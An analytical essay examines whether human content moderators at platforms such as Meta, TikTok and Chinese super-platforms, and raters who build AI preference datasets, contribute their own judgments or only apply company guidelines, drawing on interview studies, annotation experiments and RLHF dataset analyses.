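Meta also took the standards in its global rules from particular places. A former employee told Elswah that the company had built its list of dangerous organisations from American, European Union and British lists. When Meta reviewed its ban on praising such organisations, it consulted more than 100 academics, civil society representatives and other experts. In January 2024 it replaced "praise" with the narrower term "glorification". A separate policy change allowed more political discussion in some situations, such as elections. Meta's account of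 the consultation doesn't mention moderators. The company consulted outsiders about what the rule should be, but with moderators it focused mainly on sending them the right posts.

The JamiiForums example comes closest to supporting the claim about standards. A member of its team told Elswah that the platform often refuses governments' demands to remove posts because "we know why they are reporting such content". Recognising an official's motive takes local knowledge, and keeping the post up also takes a view about what citizens should be free to say. The team member doesn't make clear whether moderators or managers decide this.

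In a separate essay, *How to Moderate Cleavage on Social Media*, Elswah urges companies to use the "wisdom and perspective" of people at their moderation vendors. Her studies give companies good reason to ask those people what posts mean, but much less reason to treat moderators' opinions as their community's. The Kenyans reviewing Tanzanian posts didn't represent Tanzanians, and the firms in North Africa hired moderators for their English and interview performance, not for how well they reflected public opinion. In a conflict, the community may also have no common standard. Palestinian and Israeli moderators from Jerusalem could understand a post perfectly and still disagree about whether it should stay up.

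Some demands for local treatment are explicitly for different standards. Thakur (2026) found that Quechua women face online abuse because of their race, gender and language, and argued that platforms should give historically oppressed groups greater protection. A moderator fluent in Quechua would catch more of the abuse that existing rules prohibit, but she could give these women extra protection only if the platform changed its rules or she departed from them.

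Slurs are harder to classify, since what makes a word a slur is partly that people find it degrading. A rule against slurs therefore relies on a community's standards, but a moderator can report those standards as a fact without sharing them. A Kenyan who isn't offended by "shoga" can still know that many Kenyans use it as an insult. This becomes difficult when the community is divided. If some gay Kenyans use the word proudly for themselves and others find it degrading whoever says it, a moderator who knows this still has to choose whose view counts.

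## Whether moderators' judgments change the rules, at Chinese platforms and TikTok

In its account of how it narrowed its ban on praising dangerous organisations, Meta mentions outside experts but not moderators. At FanBase, moderators did help make policy, but the team was small and worked in-house. Research on large Chinese platforms suggests another way for moderators to change the rules. They correct the software's decisions, and the company then revises both the software and its written guidelines.

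### Block the post or keep it

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency*, used qualitative data from leading Chinese platforms to examine how moderators make discretionary decisions. They applied grounded theory, in which researchers sort their material into categories and build an explanation from them instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. This method works well for finding out what moderators take into account, but poorly for measuring how often each consideration decides a case.

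Moderators have what researchers call "bounded discretion". The government holds platforms responsible for what users publish and puts political and social security first, while the company also wants traffic. Moderators balance these demands within limits they learn tacitly, from how others respond to their decisions.

When a popular post might offend government supervisors, the moderator has to weigh the traffic it brings against the risk that the platform will be punished for keeping it up. She has to guess whether an official would notice the post and how he would read it. The punishment can far outweigh the value of the traffic. The Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* gives the example of Bluegogo, a bike-sharing company that used tank icons in a Beijing promotion in early June 2017, close to the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. The fund blames the icons for the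 company's bankruptcy.

In *Survival Comes First* (Wang, 2025), a moderator interviewed under the pseudonym Chen Lijia described learning one of these limits. A post asked why the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek hadn't assassinated Mao Zedong in Chongqing. Chen thought the question was normal, but his bosses told him to delete it. He resisted, then deleted it without understanding why. Later he worked out that the state considers Mao a great man, so nobody may suggest killing him.

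Chen said that the company's full-time employees had never let him see the moderation policies, and that his training consisted of vague examples. The limits also changed around 4 June each year, when the company began reviewing posts before publication instead of afterwards, and moderators removed even comments that praised the army. This is one man's account, given to a magazine that grew out of protests against the Chinese government, but it makes "bounded discretion" easier to picture. Chen had to infer the standard that bound him from the occasions when his bosses overruled him, whereas an official with weak discretion, in Dworkin's sense, can usually look it up.

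Zhao and Zhang argue that moderators' inconsistencies become part of how the platform governs, which makes its governance even harder for outsiders to understand. A user whose post disappears can't tell whether the law required the removal, the company wanted it or a moderator guessed.

### From a correction to a guideline

For their second article, *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance* (2026), Zhao and Zhang interviewed staff and observed the work as participants at three Chinese "super platforms", which each provide a wide range of services.

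These platforms deliberately train their software to be too strict. A simple calculation shows why that can make sense. Suppose that publishing a forbidden post costs the platform 200 times as much as holding back a harmless one. If p is the probability that a post is forbidden, the expected cost of publishing it is 200p and the expected cost of holding it is 1 − p. Holding is cheaper whenever

200p > 1 − p, or p > 1/201,

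which is about 0.5 per cent. The software should then hold a post even if it is 99 per cent likely to be harmless. The figure of 200 is invented, but any platform that fears punishment much more than lost traffic will hold a great many harmless posts.

The platform then passes the software's decisions to moderators, who judge more flexibly and take the platform's commercial interests into account. The platform uses the moderators' corrections to adjust the software and revise the guidelines they follow. The updated software and guidelines apply to later posts, and moderators correct the software's new decisions in turn.

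One of Chen's examples shows how this could work. He said that "concentration camp" was sensitive only in combination with "Xinjiang". Suppose a platform's software holds every post containing "concentration camp". Moderators restore the posts about the Second World War and delete the ones about Xinjiang. Engineers retrain the software on these decisions, so that it looks for the combination. Someone on the policy team also notices the pattern and adds a line to the guidelines allowing the term in posts about European history. New moderators then follow a written rule that came from their colleagues' decisions in individual cases.

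Zhao and Zhang think the software also helps moderators agree with one another. Moderators arrive with different preferences, and working with the software nudges them towards a fuller understanding of what the government and the company want. Zhao and Zhang regard this as a benefit, and it is one for a company that wants consistent decisions. But it makes the corrections weaker evidence of what moderators themselves think, because the company has already influenced the opinions it later learns from.

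The corrections also mostly push the software toward leniency. A moderator who reviews only the posts the software has held can show the company where the software is too strict, but not where it is too lenient, because she never sees the posts it let through. To find posts the software should have held, the company has to rely on other sources, such as users' reports, complaints from officials or moderators who notice something new.

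### Adding words to the filter

Chen was a moderator of this last kind. When he spotted coded language during manual review, he reported it to his bosses, and the company added the words to its automatic filter. The additions included "egg hole" and a deliberate misspelling of "egg fried rice". Both mock the death of Mao's eldest son in the Korean War. According to an internet legend, the son gave away his position to American bombers by cooking. Chen also told his bosses about the phrase "Tiananmen bullet holes", which they hadn't known.

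His knowledge therefore made the filter stricter at a company with more than a billion users, whereas the corrections that Zhao and Zhang describe tend to relax it. Chen said that moderators couldn't see posts that the keyword filter had already blocked, so if it blocked a recipe because a cook had accidentally misspelled "egg fried rice", no moderator at Chen's company could have restored it.

Chen had no say beyond this. He couldn't attend the strategy meetings with officials and could only guess how they went. "We're just treated as tools," he said. He had hoped good work would lead to promotion, but found he couldn't even become a formal employee.

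Some Chinese employers appear to have wanted moderators to help improve the rules as well as apply them. The Open Technology Fund collected job advertisements from 2015 to 2022. One, for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, included helping to develop its content quality rules. Another asked for someone to summarise daily data and help improve the review rules. But the Douyin advertisement gave the purpose as making content management safer and more efficient, and a worker could contribute a great deal to that without being free to argue that a rule was unjust.

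### Why TikTok's moderators might not object

Gan's *Interpretation Makes All the Difference* (2023), a Stanford undergraduate thesis, draws on interviews with TikTok moderators and on public materials. Gan argues that the moderators coped with high pressure and limited agency by coming to see themselves as part of the organisation. The company's culture then gave them new reasons to follow its guidelines and decision-making norms. This identity eventually "collapsed" when they burned out or lost faith in the job or the company. Gan also discusses how moderators were discouraged from seeking policy changes.

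If she is right, a company can't take its moderators' silence as approval of the rules. Moderators who never object may agree with the rules, or may think that objecting would be disloyal. When they review an ambiguous video, they may ask themselves what TikTok would want, in which case their decisions reflect TikTok's own judgment, or their best guess at it. The moderators most willing to criticise the rules may be those who have stopped identifying with the company, and they are also the most likely to leave.

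Moderators also had practical reasons to keep quiet. For *Unveiling*, a union-supported report, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed eleven TikTok workers in London. When decisions about a post conflicted, a quality analyst settled the matter. A former moderator, given the pseudonym Julius, said the company had also begun to report such cases automatically to its performance improvement plan. He described the plan as a way to get rid of workers who scored below 90 per cent at least three times in a row.

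A disagreement may mean that the moderator made a mistake or that the rule is unclear. Suppose that 50 moderators each review one video of the same kind in a week, and the analysts overrule half of them. Together, the cases are strong evidence that the rule needs rewriting, but if TikTok looks only at each moderator's record, it will see 25 people who made one mistake each.

Talking about the rule could also lower a moderator's score. One worker said that TikTok measured utilisation, the share of a shift spent on countable work, and that meetings didn't count towards it. An hour spent explaining a bad rule to the policy team would then have lowered her score.

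According to Gebrekidan, TikTok still used these workers' decisions to help correct and train its automated detection systems. How much a moderator's own opinion influenced the software would depend on which decisions TikTok used. If it used the analysts' final answers, the training data would not include her dissent.

Moderators can also change how colleagues apply a rule without changing the rule. The list of interpretations that TikTok moderators in North Africa wrote for new colleagues could influence thousands of decisions while the policy team still believed its wording was clear enough.

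### Where front-line findings stop

Trust and safety teams handle harmful content and behaviour for a platform, and work between moderators and executives. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current or former members of such teams for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. Most were or had been managers or directors, and 13 had once been content moderators.

Promotion is one way for front-line knowledge to reach a policy team. An interviewee called Alex brought her experience from a more front-line job into policy, where she said she decided what to do about hundreds of violent posts or accounts instead of looking at one at a time. Moderators still working in the queue need some other way to be heard, and interviews with people who were promoted can't show how often queue moderators are heard.

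Another interviewee, Josh, described a finding that did reach people outside his team. Around 2014 or 2015, the team was removing Islamic State execution videos one at a time while users uploaded new copies. It asked the company's engineers for a tool that would find every matching video for bulk removal. Asking for a better way to enforce a rule that everyone already accepts is easier than telling a policy's author that the policy is wrong.

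Distance kept other findings from reaching decision-makers. Seema, who described working with offices in India and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, said those offices had few senior leaders and decisions were made elsewhere. Even staff who worked late had only three or four hours a day in common with the United States. A moderator in Hyderabad could therefore persuade her whole office that a rule was failing and still not reach anyone who could change it. Interviewees also said other departments often saw trust and safety as a cost or an obstacle to new products.

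*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on workshops that Blackwell held in 2022 with 33 people who worked on moderation in companies, universities and nonprofits. Participants described organisational silos and executives with disproportionate influence, and Blackwell concluded that most technology workers lack the power to influence how platforms are governed. Jan Smole, a participant who had managed trust and safety processes at TikTok, called platform policies "unclear, everchanging, reactive, and overwhelming in amount and detail".

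Blackwell acknowledges that the workshops didn't include workers in more precarious jobs, and Shulruff and Menking's interviewees were mostly senior too. Neither group can report firsthand what now happens when a contractor objects. But if salaried employees with access to executives struggle to change a policy, a worker at an outside supplier probably has less chance.

At FanBase, by contrast, moderators' judgments could change the rules, at least while the company was small. Its head of policy wanted moderators to think like federal judges, who decide individual cases but also strike down bad laws. One specialist told Roberts and colleagues that when the team had 13 or 14 members, about ten of them could sit in a circle, talk for 10 or 20 minutes and leave with a new understanding without having to write it down. By the time the team had 40 members, communication had become harder and the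 company had set up a formal policy team.

### Consultation and data

A company consults moderators when it asks them what a rule should be and considers their reasons. If it studies their decisions to get results it already wanted, it is using their output as data. Similarly, a road authority that moves a sign after several crashes at a junction has learned from drivers without consulting them.

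FanBase consulted its moderators about election misinformation. The corrections in Zhao and Zhang's loop are closer to data than to consultation. A correction records that a moderator restored a post, and the company can decide whether restoring such posts serves its interests without knowing why she did it. Chen's keyword reports fall somewhere between consultation and data. He offered them voluntarily, knew what they were for and saw the company act on them. But he could only help enforce a policy that other people had chosen, and he had no comparable way to propose that the company stop blocking posts about 4 June.

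This distinction may not matter to users, since the rule changes either way, but it matters for whether moderators are constituents. A constituent's judgment has to count even when the company would have preferred a different one. Suppose managers explain why a certain kind of post must come down, and four-fifths of moderators understand the explanation but still think it should stay up. A company that regards moderators as constituents has a reason to reconsider the rule. One that regards them as instruments will retrain them, which is how the process Julius described at TikTok handled disagreement.

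Moderators may also disagree with the decisions they make. Chen deleted posts about the 2021 floods in Zhengzhou and copies of "Ten Days in Chang'an", a piece by the writer Jiang Xue. He felt so guilty that he wanted to quit, but he needed the money, and he believed someone else would delete the posts if he didn't. Software trained on his decisions would learn, correctly, that the company wanted such posts removed. But anyone who treated those decisions as his opinion would conclude that he supported the policy. The company could have found out what he thought by asking, but he said it didn't care.

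## AI preference raters under loose and detailed guidelines

Unlike Chen's employer, some AI developers have paid raters for their own opinions. Others want raters to apply the developer's judgment, so they either hire people who already share it or give raters written guidelines. The same choice can therefore be evidence of the rater's own preference or of the developer's judgment, depending on the developer's approach.

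### Personal opinion only

Raters for Meta's Community Alignment dataset had about as much freedom as a preference task can give. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons during 2025. A data-labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. In each conversation, raters read four answers from Meta's Llama model, picked their favourite and wrote the next prompt themselves.

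The instructions began with "Personal Opinion Only" and told raters to ignore the news and social media, and not to "consider what you think the company or others might value." This is a plain statement of the constituent view. A rater who tried to predict Meta's decision would have been breaking the rules, while a moderator in Phoenix kept his job by predicting an auditor's.

Meta still checked the work, but mostly for effort. Nearly a tenth of the training tasks were attention tests. In one example, three of the four answers to a prompt for a school science essay are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed anyone who failed two of these tests. Raters also had to explain some of their choices, and auditors graded the explanations as high, medium or low quality. In total, Meta removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks.

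A rater could therefore disagree with everyone else and pass, as long as she read the answers and could explain her choice. The need to explain favoured educated people, because raters had to write in English even when they were judging answers in Hindi or French. Meta had wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI, but 69 per cent of the Indian raters were men, and raters over 55 often needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues could pick out 2,215 raters who were roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, though not by education. Coyne's condition for raters to have authority was that they be a random or representative selection of the population. Community Alignment comes closer to that than a contractor's ordinary workforce does, but doesn't meet it.

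The dataset also includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. If nine raters choose one answer and the tenth chooses another, the tenth may have made a mistake, but a five-to-five split is probably a real difference of opinion. With only one rater per prompt, researchers couldn't tell a mistake from a disagreement.

### The answers on offer

A rater who is free to follow her own opinion can still choose only from the answers she is shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four answers shown are secular, a religious rater will pick the best of them, and the developer won't learn that she wanted a religious answer.

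To find out how often this happens, the researchers sorted models' answers to everyday prompts along two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression. Developers usually get a set of answers by running the same prompt several times. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four produced this way included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. When the researchers instead asked for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

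They then tested whether this affected training. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, stood in for a rater who always favoured one end of a scale, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models usually expressed the favoured value little more than the originals did. With the diverse sets, models with retrained parameters won around 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons with the originals. Real raters would presumably be less consistent than GPT-4o was here, and so have even less influence over models trained on near-identical answers.

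Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and concluded that 21 leading models' answers in English matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. This figure probably overstates the mismatch. Participants could choose among one ordinary Llama answer and three model-generated answers that the researchers had hand-picked to represent different values. The main analysis left out every choice of the ordinary answer, which Americans chose 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. Participants may have liked that answer's values or just found it better written. Adding those choices back moved people's scores towards self-expression, but in every country a substantial number still favoured security.

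The person who selects the answers influences a preference rater without instructing her, much as the designer of the four-step menu influenced the audio moderator in India.

### Crowdworkers' intuitions

Anthropic also gave its raters very little guidance in 2022. It wanted to build a helpful and harmless assistant, not survey public opinion, and thought people could recognise these qualities more easily than it could define them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers from the online labour sites Mechanical Turk and Upwork chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. In one task they picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, and picked the more harmful answer.

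Anthropic mostly let workers use "their own intuitions" about what these words meant. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value as a smaller dataset with more checking. But it found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 per cent of the data. Zhang and colleagues count 115 people in the published dataset, with one rater per prompt. Buyl and colleagues found that developers had used the dataset to train more than 240 models, so a few people's idea of harm may have influenced many models.

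Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement with its own staff, on the theory that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge well. When it later compared workers' judgements with those of its researchers, they agreed only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement came from workers misreading the answers. They often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful, but hadn't expected them to check facts. In other cases, a worker and a researcher may both have read the answers carefully and disagreed about what helpfulness requires. The worker wasn't breaking a rule then, because Anthropic had let her decide what helpfulness meant. The 63 per cent figure combines both kinds of disagreement, and nobody can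 separate them without knowing the reasons for each choice.

Workers indicated how strongly they preferred one answer over the other. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a moderate preference for a friendlier tone counted as much as revulsion at instructions for hurting someone.

### Selecting raters and splitting the question

OpenAI took more control over who rated its model's answers. Its InstructGPT project, also from 2022, used human preferences to train a language model to follow instructions. According to Buyl and colleagues, one of the project's four criteria for selecting raters was their agreement with OpenAI's researchers.

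A developer can get the judgments it wants by selecting raters who already agree with it, without writing a longer guideline. Suppose 100 careful people apply to rate medical answers, and 60 put accuracy first while 40 put reassurance first. If the developer's researchers also put accuracy first, a test that scores applicants on agreement with the researchers will mostly pass the 60. The developer can then tell these raters to use their own judgment, and they will mostly reproduce the researchers' ranking. Their choices will look like independent support for that ranking, although the developer turned away most of the people who would have disagreed.

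The test would also screen out careless applicants, which is a good reason to use one. But like the accuracy score in Phoenix, it marks careful dissenters wrong along with careless readers. Agreement was only one of OpenAI's four criteria, so it is hard to know how much selecting for it narrowed the range of opinion.

Another approach is to ask raters about each quality separately, so they don't have to make the hardest judgment, which is how much each quality matters. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers first judged whether each answer was safe, considering 14 predefined categories of harm. They then compared answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. The worker records both results, and the researchers decide how to balance them when they design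 the training method.

According to Buyl and colleagues, the PKU dataset, which comes from the same line of work at Peking University, has 19 categories. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them, and a safe answer must rank above an unsafe one for safety. Like a short moderation rulebook, these rules list the kinds of harm a rater should look for and resolve one kind of conflict in advance, but she still has to decide whether, for example, a vague description of tax fraud falls under white-collar crime.

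### With and without a detailed guideline

These projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a guideline. The best test of that effect is an experiment in which people labelled hateful posts, reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one belief set out in a guideline. A survey of opinion such as Community Alignment is descriptive, and Facebook's rulebook for its moderators is prescriptive.

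Röttger and colleagues think labels can usefully capture the range of people's beliefs or apply a single policy, but warn that labels collected without choosing between these aims achieve neither. Anthropic's 2022 data seem open to this objection. Most of the data came from 20 people, too few for a good survey of beliefs, and they used their own definitions rather than a shared policy.

In the experiment, 60 annotators were randomly divided into three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group used a detailed guideline to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. The third group was included to separate the effect of the guideline from the effect of the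 question, since the first two groups differed in both.

| Group | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance makes a large difference here. The first group's two figures imply a chance agreement of about 67 per cent, which would happen if each member gave the same label to roughly four posts in five. The group's 74 per cent agreement was only slightly better than that. With the detailed guideline, annotators closed most of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

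This is strong evidence for the instrument view. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the second group probably didn't contain 20 people who already felt the same about hate. The guideline led them to set aside much of their own opinion, as Willner had hoped Facebook's moderators would when given a list of observable features.

People in the third group, who were told to apply a standard and given a brief definition of it, agreed with each other no more than people in the first group, who were asked for their feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that people with a short definition mostly fell back on their own views. Similarly, a developer that gives AI raters a few sentences about helpfulness and harm may believe it has given them a policy when they are still using their intuitions.

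Average agreement of 93.7 per cent could come from different patterns of disagreement. If one annotator in 20 disagreed with the rest on about 126 of the 200 posts and everyone agreed on the others, that would suggest occasional slips. The average would be the same if the group split evenly on about 24 posts and agreed on the other 176, which would suggest that the guideline didn't settle those 24. Röttger and colleagues published the labels and guideline, so other researchers can check which pattern occurred. They expect any guideline to have some gaps, and say that disagreement should prompt whoever wrote it to ask whether it is inadequate. TikTok's London moderators described a process that put the same kind of disagreement on their personal records.

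The experiment was small, and its authors call it illustrative. It involved a yes-or-no question about short posts, while a preference rater may have to compare two long answers that are each better in some respects. No guideline is likely to remove the last few percentage points of disagreement, either. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), which builds on the same distinction, points out that experts may differ even when they apply criminal law.

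### Consensus, conflict and indifference

While the Röttger experiment measured agreement between people, Buyl and colleagues asked how often raters' choices agree with a set of written principles, and when those principles leave raters a choice. They took 21 one-sentence principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on how a chatbot should behave. The principles include being as helpful as possible, not saying racist or sexist things, protecting free speech and not appearing to give official professional advice.

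For each pair of answers, each principle can favour the first, the second or neither. This leaves three possibilities for the principles taken together.

In a consensus, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. If someone needs an emergency number, "911" is better than "You should call the emergency telephone number", and no principle is likely to favour the second answer. Buyl and colleagues hold that the rater has no legitimate discretion in such cases.

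Principles conflict when some favour one answer and others favour the other. For a user in pain, "Take an aspirin" may be more immediately helpful, while "See a doctor" refers the user to an expert. The guidelines don't settle which principle takes priority, so the rater has to decide.

If no principle favors one response over another, the rater still has to choose, but she can't use any of the principles to explain or justify her choice. Buyl and colleagues call this unconstrained discretion.

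They defined a rater's arbitrariness as the share of consensus cases in which she chose the answer that the principles opposed:

arbitrariness = P(rater opposes the consensus, given that there is one and she states a preference).

They applied this to 2,354 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and 16,422 from the PKU data. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither response. Where they agreed, the human labels went against them 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent in the PKU data.

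A developer can't easily eliminate the cases that need discretion by changing its list of principles. If it adds principles, there will be fewer pairs of responses where no principle favors either one, but more pairs where principles conflict. Removing or narrowing controversial principles has the opposite effect. Facebook faced a similar problem when each new exception to its rules needed its own boundaries.

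Buyl and colleagues also used the conflicts to work out which principles raters prioritised. For each pair of principles, they counted how often the human label matched each one when the two clashed. They then gave each principle a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts which principle will prevail. In Anthropic's data, no principle prevailed every time. Rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom.

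They object that fundamental rights such as free expression should not rank so low. But the workers who produced these data were trying to provoke harmful answers and pick out the worse one. A worker who does that well will favour whatever counts against harm, even if she values free speech highly. Her choices show what mattered for the task and should not be read as her political philosophy.

### Why 28.9 per cent isn't a rate of disobedience

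Raters opposed clear principles in more than a quarter of cases, and Buyl and colleagues compare today's alignment process to a kangaroo court. But the raters were never given these 21 principles, so the finding doesn't show that they ignored their instructions. Anthropic's workers relied on their own intuitions about harm, and the PKU raters had a list of harm categories.

The worker's actual instruction could also lead her away from the consensus. If both answers are harmless but one is more helpful, the principles will favour the helpful one. The worker, however, has to say which is more harmful, and because she sees no difference, she picks either. The dataset presumably records the other answer as the preferred one, so about half of such choices would count as arbitrary.

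A consensus can also rest on a single principle. If one answer includes the phrase "I'm so happy for you" and the other doesn't, the principle against a human-like identity may favour the second. If the other 20 principles favour neither answer, that counts as a consensus, and a rater who prefers the warmer answer has opposed it. To agree with the consensus, she would have to treat a minor consideration as decisive.

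Buyl and colleagues also had no direct way of knowing what each principle required, so they asked GPT-4o which response each principle favoured, one principle at a time, and allowed it to answer that neither was better. They showed it each pair in both orders and excluded cases where the order changed its answer. This removes errors caused by response order, but GPT-4o might still consistently misjudge cruelty or racism. They acknowledge that applying even a single principle can take discretion, and that their results may favour GPT-4o's perspective.

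A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a right answer about what the principles favour in each consensus case. If the raters match it 82.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o also matches it 82.5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in

2 × 0.175 × 0.825 = 28.9 per cent

of cases. The raters would then have gone against the principles in 17.5 per cent of cases, even though the measured rate was 28.9. Nobody knows GPT-4o's real error rate on this task, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

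The number is better described as how often a dataset's labels differ from GPT-4o's reading of principles the raters hadn't seen. It is still useful to a developer that plans to train a model on old preference data and hopes the model will follow a new list of principles. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the raters were careless, followed different instructions or held different values.

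The lower rate in the PKU data fits the idea that more structured instructions produce more predictable labels. But the two datasets have different prompts, answers and raters, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than Röttger's comparison of random groups. The PKU raters also judged safety and helpfulness separately, and went against the consensus in 14.0 per cent of their safety choices and 20.0 per cent of their helpfulness choices. The higher rate for helpfulness isn't surprising, because someone judging only helpfulness should sometimes prefer an answer that principles about harm oppose.

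### From the raters' choices to the model

Buyl and colleagues then asked whether models trained on these choices rank the principles as the raters did. They calculated the share of pairs of principles that raters and models put in a different order. Identical rankings would score 0 per cent, completely reversed rankings 100, and unrelated rankings about 50.

| Source of the choices | Against consensus: Anthropic, PKU | Ranking differs from raters': Anthropic, PKU |
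|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 29%, 14% | – |
| Reward model built on Llama 3 | 22%, 14% | 14%, 16% |
| Reward model built on Mistral | 23%, 13% | 21%, 16% |
| Llama 3, before and after training | 66 to 67%, 48 to 50% | 69 to 71%, 51 to 52% |
| Mistral, before and after training | 8 to 9%, 59 to 60% | 39 to 44%, 42 to 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16%, 8% | 53%, 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9%, 7% | 37%, 22% |
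| GPT-4o | under 1%, under 1% | 35%, 25% |

The reward models ranked the principles much as the raters did. On Anthropic's data, they also opposed the consensus less often than the raters did, perhaps because some human choices were random slips, which a reward model can't predict and so doesn't repeat. It would be more likely to learn a preference that many raters shared.

The language models trained with those reward models agreed less with the raters' rankings. Reinforcement learning should have brought them closer, but in all four comparisons the model's ranking differed from the raters' slightly more after training than before. The changes were within the margin of error, so training probably made little difference to this measure.

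Buyl and colleagues conclude that the raters' discretion may not carry over from a reward model to a language model. This would matter if it held generally, since users talk to the language model. But they tested the language models by asking them which of two answers was better. The training had rewarded the models for writing good answers, and a model could learn to do that without becoming better at judging pairs. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers could have tested what users would experience by examining the answers that the trained models wrote.

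The figures for individual models also need careful interpretation. Buyl and colleagues write that Llama 3 and Mistral opposed the consensus over half the time, but on Anthropic's data Mistral did so in only 8 or 9 per cent of cases. The calculation leaves out cases where a model declined to choose, so a model's rate partly depends on which pairs it judged. GPT-4o's near-perfect score is to be expected, because it had defined the consensus. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are also several generations old.

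### What unpublished guidelines leave unknown

The four things a worker can add are hard to identify in any of these datasets. To tell whether a rater departed from a rule or filled a gap in the rules, someone outside the company would need to know which guidelines were in force on the day she made her choice. Developers don't publish the guidelines their raters currently use, so outsiders usually can't make either judgment about current models.

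AI companies do write long policies of this kind, such as Meta's internal "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters reported on in August 2025. But a written policy doesn't ensure that raters work from it, because content moderators often worked from something else. In Phoenix they followed a team leader's rule about choking, and in India they used short personal lists of dos and don'ts. An AI rater might similarly have a 200-page policy open but rely on five things she remembers from training.

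Without the guidelines, it is also unclear whether developers rank their principles or leave the ranking to raters, how often they change the instructions, and whether a rater who disagrees with an expert's answer loses work. Community Alignment has raters' explanations and many prompts with several raters, but it was deliberately designed without a policy for them to follow. The Röttger experiment has a policy and 20 people per post, but no AI outputs. Anthropic's dataset has AI outputs, but only one choice per prompt.

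A developer could fill much of this gap without publishing its policy. It could give a few hundred of its own pairs of answers to three groups of raters, as Röttger and colleagues did. One group would get the full guideline, one a short summary, and one a request for personal opinion. If raters in the first group agreed with each other far more than raters in the other two did, their choices would depend mostly on the guideline. If agreement was about equal in all three groups and they made much the same choices, the raters with the full guideline would probably be relying on judgments they already had.

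## Models that apply the written policy in place of people

If moderators only carry out a written policy, a language model given the same policy and posts should reach the same decisions, and companies can now test this. Where the decisions differ, the moderators may have added something that isn't in the policy, or either the moderators or the model may have misjudged the post.

Suppose a policy bans insults based on disability, and a user calls a politician's tax plan lame. Experienced moderators leave the post up, but the model removes it. The moderators may have learned an unwritten rule in training that the ban covers only insults aimed at people. Or they may have forgotten a line in the policy that covers the word. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone has to check the policy and ask the moderators.

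### OpenAI's method of 2023

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to apply a written policy with GPT-4, its main language model at the time. Policy experts first write a guideline, then choose and label a small set of examples, which OpenAI calls a golden set. GPT-4 labels the same examples from the policy, without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite it. They repeat the labelling and revision until they are satisfied. The company can then moderate with the finished policy, or train a smaller and cheaper model on GPT-4's labels. OpenAI claimed that the method cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

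In the tax plan example, the experts might notice that they never said whom an insult had to target. They would add "aimed at a person or group", and GPT-4 would probably leave the post up on the next run.

When a moderator in Phoenix disagreed with an auditor, the moderator lost a point. When a model's label differs from the one OpenAI's experts chose, the experts treat the difference as a possible fault in the policy. Röttger and colleagues recommend treating disagreements among human annotators the same way. This is easier with a model because rerunning it is quick and nobody's job depends on the result.

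But the experts end up with a policy tailored to GPT-4. They clarify the phrases that GPT-4 applies differently than they do, and have no reason to clarify a vague phrase that it happens to apply the same way. A new moderator or another company's model might apply that phrase quite differently.

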